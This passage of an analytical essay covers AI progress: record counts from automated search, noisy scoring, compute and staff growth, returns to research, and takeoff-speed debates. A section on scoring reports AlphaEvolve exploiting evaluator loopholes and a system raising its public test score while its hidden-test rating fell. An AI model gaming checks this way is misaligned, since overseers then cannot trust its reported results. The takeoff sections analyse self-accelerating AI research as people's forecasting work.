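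Of the 120 records, 100 are constructions and 20 are numerical bounds. All but three of the constructions are packings, such as fitting 34 pentagons into the smallest possible triangle. Huang and colleagues count one final result for each problem instance or parameter setting, so packing 34 pentagons and packing 35 would count as two records, while repeated improvements to the same packing count once. The total depends heavily on how many similar instances Épi worked on. It also leaves out unsuccessful attempts, so the success rate can't be calculated from it.

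The sizes of the gains are just as hard to compare. Épi shortened the side of the pentagons' triangle by 0.0445%. On a water-network problem, it raised the proven lower bound on the cost by about 1%, from 655.5 to 662.8. Because a network with almost exactly that cost was already known, the same result cut the remaining uncertainty about the minimum by a factor of about 700,000.

The count does not include Épi's proof of a new case of Tuza's conjecture, a problem about triangles in networks. A program checked the finite calculations, but extending them to infinitely many cases required a mathematical argument.

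### Why scoring must be reliable

Selection can't help if the score rewards luck. In 8 of 20 trials in Zanolini and Le's training experiments, a test that compared single runs accepted a change that only renamed a variable. In the ECDSA.Fail contest, entrants could alter the random test inputs without changing their design, and 19 of 400 accepted entries did only that. Such false records can make progress look faster than it is. In one simulation, the recorded gains added up to more than twice the true ones.

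Averaging over more runs reduces this problem, but the number of runs needed rises steeply as gains shrink. If a gain is as large as the typical random variation between runs, about 8 runs of each version are enough to detect it at two standard errors. A gain one-tenth as large needs about 800. A search with a noisy test can therefore appear to reach a plateau when the remaining improvements are too small to detect with the runs available.

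Even an evaluator with no noise can reward the wrong thing. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited loopholes, for instance when an evaluator checked a condition only at selected points. In the programming contests that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, a higher score on the public tests did not always mean a higher score on the hidden ones. On one problem, a system's public score rose while its rating on the hidden tests fell by 1,610 points.

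The choice of score also affects how long a plateau lasts. One problem was to arrange cylinders so that they all touched one another. Georgiev and colleagues found that scoring the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than counting the touching pairs. The distance score rewards moves that bring cylinders closer together, much as Avida rewarded simpler functions, which helped its digital organisms evolve a complex one.

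### Research with costly experiments or no agreed score

Suppose a search must test 2,000 proposals, 20 at a time. If each test takes 100 seconds, the search takes less than three hours. If each test is a two-week experiment, it takes almost four years. Better proposals would shorten both searches, but they would have to improve far more to make the slower one practical.

Small preliminary tests can help. AgenticEvolve describes a system that lets an agent run its own experiments between formal evaluations. But a search that tested only small networks might have discarded the transformer, whose advantage grew with compute.

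The loop can't rank proposals without an agreed score. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem, but most of their problems already had a numerical goal. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that subject experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead to valid solutions. A chart of results in a field without a ready-made score could show a long plateau and then rapid improvement, even if the only change was that researchers had decided what to measure.

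## Growing investment and the arguments over a sudden jump

Landscape models measure the length of a plateau in attempts, so its length in years depends on how many attempts a field makes each year. On a fully random landscape, each improvement takes about twice as many attempts as the one before. The table shows a hypothetical case in which the first improvement takes 1,000 attempts.

| Improvement | Attempts needed | Wait if attempts double every year | Wait at 1,000 attempts a year |
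|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1 year | 2 years |
| 3 | 4,000 | 1 year | 4 years |
| 4 | 8,000 | 1 year | 8 years |

If each improvement takes twice as many attempts as the last, the wait between improvements equals the time in which effort doubles. So if effort doubles every year, improvements arrive once a year, and the rising number of attempts needed shows in the dates only when growth stops. A field that levels off at 8,000 attempts a year, having just waited one year for an improvement, waits two years for the next, then four, then eight.

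These waits are averages, and growth also makes unusually long waits less likely. Suppose an improvement takes, on average, as many attempts as the field will make in the coming year. At constant effort, the wait would exceed two years 14% of the time. If effort grows smoothly and doubles every year, that falls to 5%, because the field makes twice as many attempts in the second year as in the first. A stalled field with a growing budget therefore becomes more likely to advance with each month, although no single attempt becomes more likely to succeed. However, Yin and Wang found that long stalls tend to precede long further waits, which would work against this effect.

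A long wait caused by bad luck can also lead to a burst of improvements. If an improvement takes two years to arrive, effort has quadrupled by then, but the next improvement needs only twice as many attempts as the delayed one normally would. With average luck from then on, the next three improvements take about 7, 9 and 10 months. A chart of this field would show a plateau followed by faster progress, caused only by chance and a growing budget.

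The arithmetic depends on each improvement costing twice as much as the last. Under Yin and Wang's record law, by contrast, a field that doubled its total attempts every year would set almost twice as many records each year as the year before. The arithmetic also does not determine the size of each improvement.

Another assumption is that attempts can run in parallel. Philip Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, argues that standard growth models wrongly assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Researchers have to divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. If each experiment takes three months and has to build on the last, a field gets four rounds a year however many teams it has. Duplicated work slows progress less than this. If doubling the number of researchers yields only 41% more useful attempts, a field that doubles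 its staff every year gets an improvement every two years instead of every year.

### How fast the inputs are growing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) tracks training runs and chips, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* tracks company spending. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* estimates the growth in total staff, not only researchers.

| Input | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train a frontier language model | 5× | 5 months |
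| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× | 6 months |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× | 8 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Employees at Anthropic | 2.4× | 9 months |
| Employees at OpenAI | 2× | 12 months |
| Employees at Google DeepMind | 1.4× | 25 months |

If each improvement needs twice the effort of the last, these figures imply an improvement every five months or every two years, depending on which input counts as effort. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

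A company's compute can grow much faster than the number of attempts it can make, because each frontier training run also uses more compute. Since 2023, the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49% a year. If Anthropic's spending quadruples in a year and each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much, its compute grows roughly sixfold. But the compute in a frontier training run grows fivefold a year, so the number of full-size runs the company could afford rises by only about a fifth. At OpenAI's rate of spending growth, the number would fall slightly. These figures are rough because the trends cover different periods and much of the compute is used to serve customers.

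An idea testable on a small network of fixed size could therefore get several times as many attempts every year, while an idea that works only at full scale gets about as many as before. Small tests already take a large share of resources. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to media reports cited in Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. The same hardware also supports more automated work than it used to. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

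The leading companies' compute can't grow faster than the world's total indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute has grown faster than the total, and may make up a much larger share of it within a few years. A company whose compute grows fourfold a year while the total grows 2.5-fold increases its share by 60% a year. If it started with 10%, it would have all the world's compute in about five years. After that, its compute could grow no faster than the total, and under the doubling rule its improvements would come every nine months instead of every six.

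Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving at its current rate, spending would have to rise by about 68% a year for total computing power to grow 2.5-fold a year, reaching almost $8 trillion a year after four years.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment, points to a possible earlier limit. It estimates that the compute for a leading training run costs about $500 million, and that the next generation will cost $1 billion to $10 billion. If that investment doesn't bring in revenue, companies may cut it sharply. Progress would then depend more on better algorithms, and the waits would begin to lengthen, as in the table's last column.

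### Whether ideas take more effort to find

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* discusses a standard economic model of research. Let *A* be the level of a technology, such as the efficiency of a type of software, and *I* the research input. The proportional growth rate of *A* is then

θ*A*⁻ᵝ*I*^λ

where θ is a constant, β measures how much harder new ideas become as *A* rises, and λ measures how much extra input helps. Economists call the ratio *r* = λ/β the returns to research. Whenever *A* doubles, researchers need 2¹ᐟʳ times as much input to double it again in the same time.

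The best data come from computer chess, for which Erdil and colleagues estimated an *r* of 0.83. At that value, each doubling of efficiency would take 2.3 times as much research input as the last (2.0 to 2.8 times within one standard error). This is close to the factor of two on a fully random landscape, although the economic model contains no landscape. In other fields, including computer vision and reinforcement learning, the typical estimate of *r* was above 1. An *r* of 1.25, for example, would mean that each doubling took 1.7 times as much input as the last. The data in these fields are too poor to establish that *r* exceeds 1.

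Both kinds of estimate imply that ideas take more effort to find as a field advances. Language models have shown no obvious slowdown, since the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. But effort grew rapidly in those years, so it could have offset rising difficulty and kept the gains steady.

### The rise of human intelligence

So far, growing investment only speeds up or smooths a series of improvements. Some writers expect a more abrupt change, and their best-known argument comes from human evolution. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* describes how humans became much more capable within a few million years of diverging from chimpanzees, very rapidly compared with earlier progress. The argument is that AI might at some point improve just as rapidly.

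Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, argues that a fairly small change to an ape's brain opened up many fields at once, and that an equally small change to an AI system's design could do the same. Our ancestors' brains evolved while they chipped handaxes, carried water and outwitted one another, yet much the same brains later designed nuclear power stations. Natural selection adds a few genes at a time, so Yudkowsky infers that the change behind these new abilities was fairly small.

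In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction rather than usefulness, and that general ability mattered little to selection until late in human ancestry. A process that steadily improves the trait it selects for can change other traits very quickly. AI developers select for usefulness from the start, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise more smoothly. AI Impacts' technology records offer some support, because most of the jumps they list were in features such as ship size rather than in how well a product did its main job.

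Yudkowsky answers that Christiano has explained why evolution did not select for general intelligence earlier, but not why general intelligence took so few changes when it did evolve. Those changes were possible regardless of which traits selection favored.

The human case shows that a modest change to some brains can produce a large gain in general ability, but present AI systems differ greatly from apes' brains, and a similar change may not be available to them. The case is also weaker evidence of a leap than it first appears. If selection for general ability began late, progress may have been steady and rapid from then on, and look sudden only because it happened so long ago. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises Christiano's reply, but its author moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast transition.

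Christiano's reply is most convincing for abilities that developers measure and reward. An ability that nobody tests could still improve quickly as a by-product of training for something else, just as humans can build nuclear power stations although our ancestors were never selected for doing so.

### A missing component

A second argument is that AI may lack one component that would make all its other resources suddenly useful. I. J. Good made a version of it in 1959. He thought it likely that no machine brain would be "really useful until it is somewhere near to the critical size", in which case the world would go quickly from having no very good machines to having many.

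Suppose a system's performance on long projects equals its score on its weakest skill. If it scores 60 out of 100 on planning, coding and writing but 10 on learning from experience, its performance is 10. A method that raised learning from experience to 60 would raise performance sixfold without more compute, so the jump would be large relative to the inputs as well as fast.

Learning on the job is a plausible source of a sudden jump in AI capability. In one scenario in the *International AI Safety Report*, developers struggle for years to make systems that keep learning new skills after training, and progress slows. If someone solved that problem all at once, capability could jump instead.

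Christiano doubts that a single method would suddenly raise the weakest skill from 10 to 60. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so methods that raise the skill to 20 or 30 should come first. Even those would double or triple performance, so developers have a strong reason to look for them. He also sees little sign in the history of technology of secret ingredients that produce such jumps, and thinks past AI applications have depended relatively little on single insights.

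Yudkowsky answers that a slightly worse version of a technology may be nearly worthless. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was close to doing so but produced hardly any power. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency had both most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. His other examples include the Wright brothers' aeroplane and two DeepMind programs: AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

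The disagreement is partly about what to measure. An aeroplane that can't quite take off is useless for transport, but engineers can still measure increases in its lift. AI Impacts estimates that the first aeroplane was only a few years ahead of the trend in speed, so the step in performance was modest. Nuclear weapons are better evidence for Yudkowsky's view because they were thousands of years ahead of the earlier trend, although physicists had seen the possibility some years before.

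Supplying missing components has already produced small jumps in AI. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of models improving sharply at adding large numbers once people asked them to work step by step. This technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, helps only models above a certain size. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that this threshold is the size at which the technique starts to outperform ordinary prompting, and that overall performance with the technique improves smoothly as models grow.

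The same paper acknowledges a more worrying case, in which someone outside an AI company could discover a technique that greatly improves models already in public use. Millions of people would then gain abilities that the company had never tested for safety, and no increase in spending would have given warning.

### AI research that speeds itself up

The third argument concerns feedback. If AI systems did all AI research and the amount of compute stayed fixed, each doubling of software efficiency would allow twice as many of them to run, which would double the research input. Depending on the value of *r*, progress would then slow down if the next doubling needed more than twice the input, or speed up if it needed less.

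The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year and that λ is 1, so that input is fully parallel.

| Returns to research (*r*) | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 1.15 years | 3.6 years | 21 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.25 | 0.87 years | 0.29 years | 5.8 years |

In the last row, the waits shrink so fast that the model predicts unlimited efficiency within eight years. Economists call this hyperbolic growth. No real process could reach that point, but the early part of the curve could be realistic. A modest difference in *r* separates hyperbolic growth from a steady slowdown, and estimates of *r* for software fall on both sides of 1.

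Yudkowsky compares this threshold to the one in a nuclear reactor. If each fission causes 0.999 others on average, the reaction shrinks about 22,000-fold over 10,000 generations. If each causes 1.001, it grows by about the same factor. Christiano argues that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky accepts this but thinks the mediocre stage could be very short.

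Both could be right. Suppose AI does some share of research work instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace. Automating half the work doubles the speed of research, automating 90% makes it ten times as fast, and automating 99% a hundred times. There is a mediocre stage, but most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few tasks. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace by October 2026 would fit the early part of this process.

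The formula for fixed compute also leaves out experiments, as DeepMind acknowledges in its paper, and this makes it too optimistic. If half the time on a project goes to waiting for experiments, making everything else a hundred times faster does not quite double the pace. Experiments were already the main use of OpenAI's compute in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that researchers have to manage unclear goals and may wait a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm helped. But the formula also holds compute fixed when it is growing, which makes the result too pessimistic.

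Recent data suggest that the amount of automated work does not yet determine how fast AI improves. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has been doubling about every month, a rate that would multiply it about 4,000-fold in a year. But the frontier of the Epoch index was still rising by 14 points a year in November 2026. Either most of this use adds little, or something else, such as compute for experiments, now limits progress.

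Forecasters don't agree on how much the feedback will matter. In a pilot study that the *International AI Safety Report* cites, specialists in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20% that, within the next few years, six years' worth of progress would happen in two. Skilled general forecasters gave 8%, or 18% if AI came to outperform people on month-long research projects. In a separate survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 20% to explosive growth within two years of machines outperforming people at every task.

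### Many teams and many subproblems

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* makes the most detailed case against large jumps. It assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities won't jump far if compute, data and research effort increase gradually. It doesn't assume that progress will be slow.

When thousands of people work on a goal, they divide it into subproblems. Some of these are complements, meaning that the goal requires all of them. For example, a system might have four skills, rated 50, 52, 55 and 58, and perform only as well as its weakest. A breakthrough that raises the first skill from 50 to 90 would lift performance only to 52, because the second skill would then be the weakest.

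Other subproblems are substitutes, so progress on one can make up for a lack of progress on another. Overall progress is then the sum of many contributions, and the individual jumps average out. Suppose a hundred teams each have a 10% chance every year of raising their own part by 10 points, and the overall score is the average of the parts. Each team goes years without success and then jumps 10 points, but the overall score rises by about 1 point a year, typically give or take 0.3.

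Researchers also tend to solve the easy parts first, which makes a single decisive insight harder to find later.

Both halves of the argument have a weak point. With complements, a breakthrough in the weakest skill has little effect if the other skills are nearly as weak, but a large effect if that skill lags far behind the rest, as in the missing-component argument. DeepMind's reasoning depends on developers keeping the skills roughly level. They have good reason to work on the weakest one, but their efforts may not improve it. With substitutes, the averaging works only if the teams succeed at different times. A correlation of just 0.2 between them would raise the typical variation from 0.3 points to about 1.4. AI teams share many ingredients, such as base models and chips, which could make their successes coincide. The paper claims only that progress on different subproblems is partly uncorrelated.

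The evidence it cites from AI is fairly reassuring about broad measures. One study predicted the average error on 17 tasks to within a percentage point, using models trained with a twentieth of the compute. Another extrapolated overall benchmark scores across a tenfold increase in compute with errors of up to 20 points, so large surprises are still possible. On individual tasks, the researchers found only a few cases where performance jumped from guessing to over 90% in one step. In the two cases they describe, the larger model used roughly ten times as much compute or more.

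The paper's safety plans can tolerate unexpected jumps that are not too large, too frequent or too general. For example, they can tolerate a model suddenly becoming good at one narrow task, because its other weaknesses would still limit what it could do in the real world.

An important exception is that a large enough change of paradigm could create new subproblems and a different rate of progress, which might make past technologies a poor guide. DeepMind's researchers say they would then have to rethink their approach. They think such a change is unlikely soon, because the current paradigm has most of the money and expertise, continues to work, and has no mature rival. These are reasons to expect a change of paradigm to be rare, but they don't indicate how large its effect would be. They also discourage people from developing alternatives, so a successful one might come with little warning.

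### Smooth progress that is still fast

Even if capability responds smoothly to inputs, it can change very rapidly when the inputs surge. Suppose a capability score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in research effort. If effort normally grows tenfold a year and automation then raises it a thousandfold in one year, the score gains 30 points that year instead of 10, even though it still follows the same curve. DeepMind's researchers accept that expert-level automation of AI research could in this way cause a large jump in capability as measured against calendar time.

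Christiano's "slow takeoff" is likewise slow only by comparison. He expects the world economy to double over four years before it first doubles in one. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year it takes about 23 years.

*Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares fast but continuous AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden breaks but is too steep for anyone to want to ski down. It discusses Tom Davidson's economic model, which predicted in 2023 that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. During that time, the amount of compute, adjusted for improvements in software, would grow 10,000-fold, or more than twentyfold a year.

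If capability follows inputs smoothly, a company can test its models for safety after every doubling of compute or research effort and expect no enormous change between tests. But the time between tests could shrink from months to days. DeepMind's researchers therefore expect AI to do much of the safety work too, so that this work speeds up along with everything else.

### Four scenarios for 2030

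The *International AI Safety Report* finds little agreement among experts and does not choose between these views. It presents four scenarios for 2030, developed with the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and considers all four plausible.

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, with a lot of human support | Airliner speeds, which levelled off after 1960 |
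| Progress slows | Longer computer tasks, as a useful assistant | Antibiotics, after the easy discoveries ran out |
| Progress continues | Many professional tasks that take people a month | Computer chips, which doubled in power about every two years |
| Progress accelerates | Most or all cognitive work, at human level or above | DNA sequencing between 2000 and 2020 |

None of the four shows a long plateau followed by a jump. DNA sequencing comes closest, because new methods drove its acceleration. The stall scenario, in which AI capabilities remain largely unchanged after 2025, has not begun to come true, since the Epoch frontier kept rising through 2026.

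According to the report, specific abilities can appear unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily, and nobody can yet reliably predict when they will appear. The forecasts it cites have already proved too cautious in at least one area. Experts gave even odds that AI would solve 55% of FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had nearly solved even the benchmark's hardest tier. The same model was on trend in the Epoch index, so the forecasting error is better evidence of rapid progress than of a general jump.

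### Which arguments need a rugged landscape

The feedback argument would work even on a landscape with a single peak. It requires only that *r* be above 1 and that there be enough compute for experiments. The effort arithmetic doesn't require local peaks either, because improvements also become rarer when every attempt is an independent draw from the same distribution.

The human evolution argument may even count against local peaks. Each of our ancestors had to survive and reproduce, which suggests the route from ape to human was mostly uphill, or at least level. Yudkowsky's argument depends instead on the landscape becoming very steep somewhere.

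A missing component interacts strongly with the other parts, since it is of little use without them. But a system that lacks one is stuck on a local peak only if no single change would improve it. If adding the component would help immediately but nobody has thought of it, the plateau is more like the long wait at a saddle point in the model of Bakhtin and colleagues.

The argument from a change of paradigm depends most on ruggedness. Developers have adapted their chips, data and software to the current approach, so replacing any one of them may make results worse even if replacing them all would make results better. In computer vision, growing investment opened a gradual route to a new design. Transformers did worse than the older convolutional networks when both trained on about a million images, and overtook them only with considerably more data, so switching with a small dataset would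 have made results worse. But the older networks also improved with more data, so the field could enlarge its datasets first and change the design afterwards, improving at both steps.
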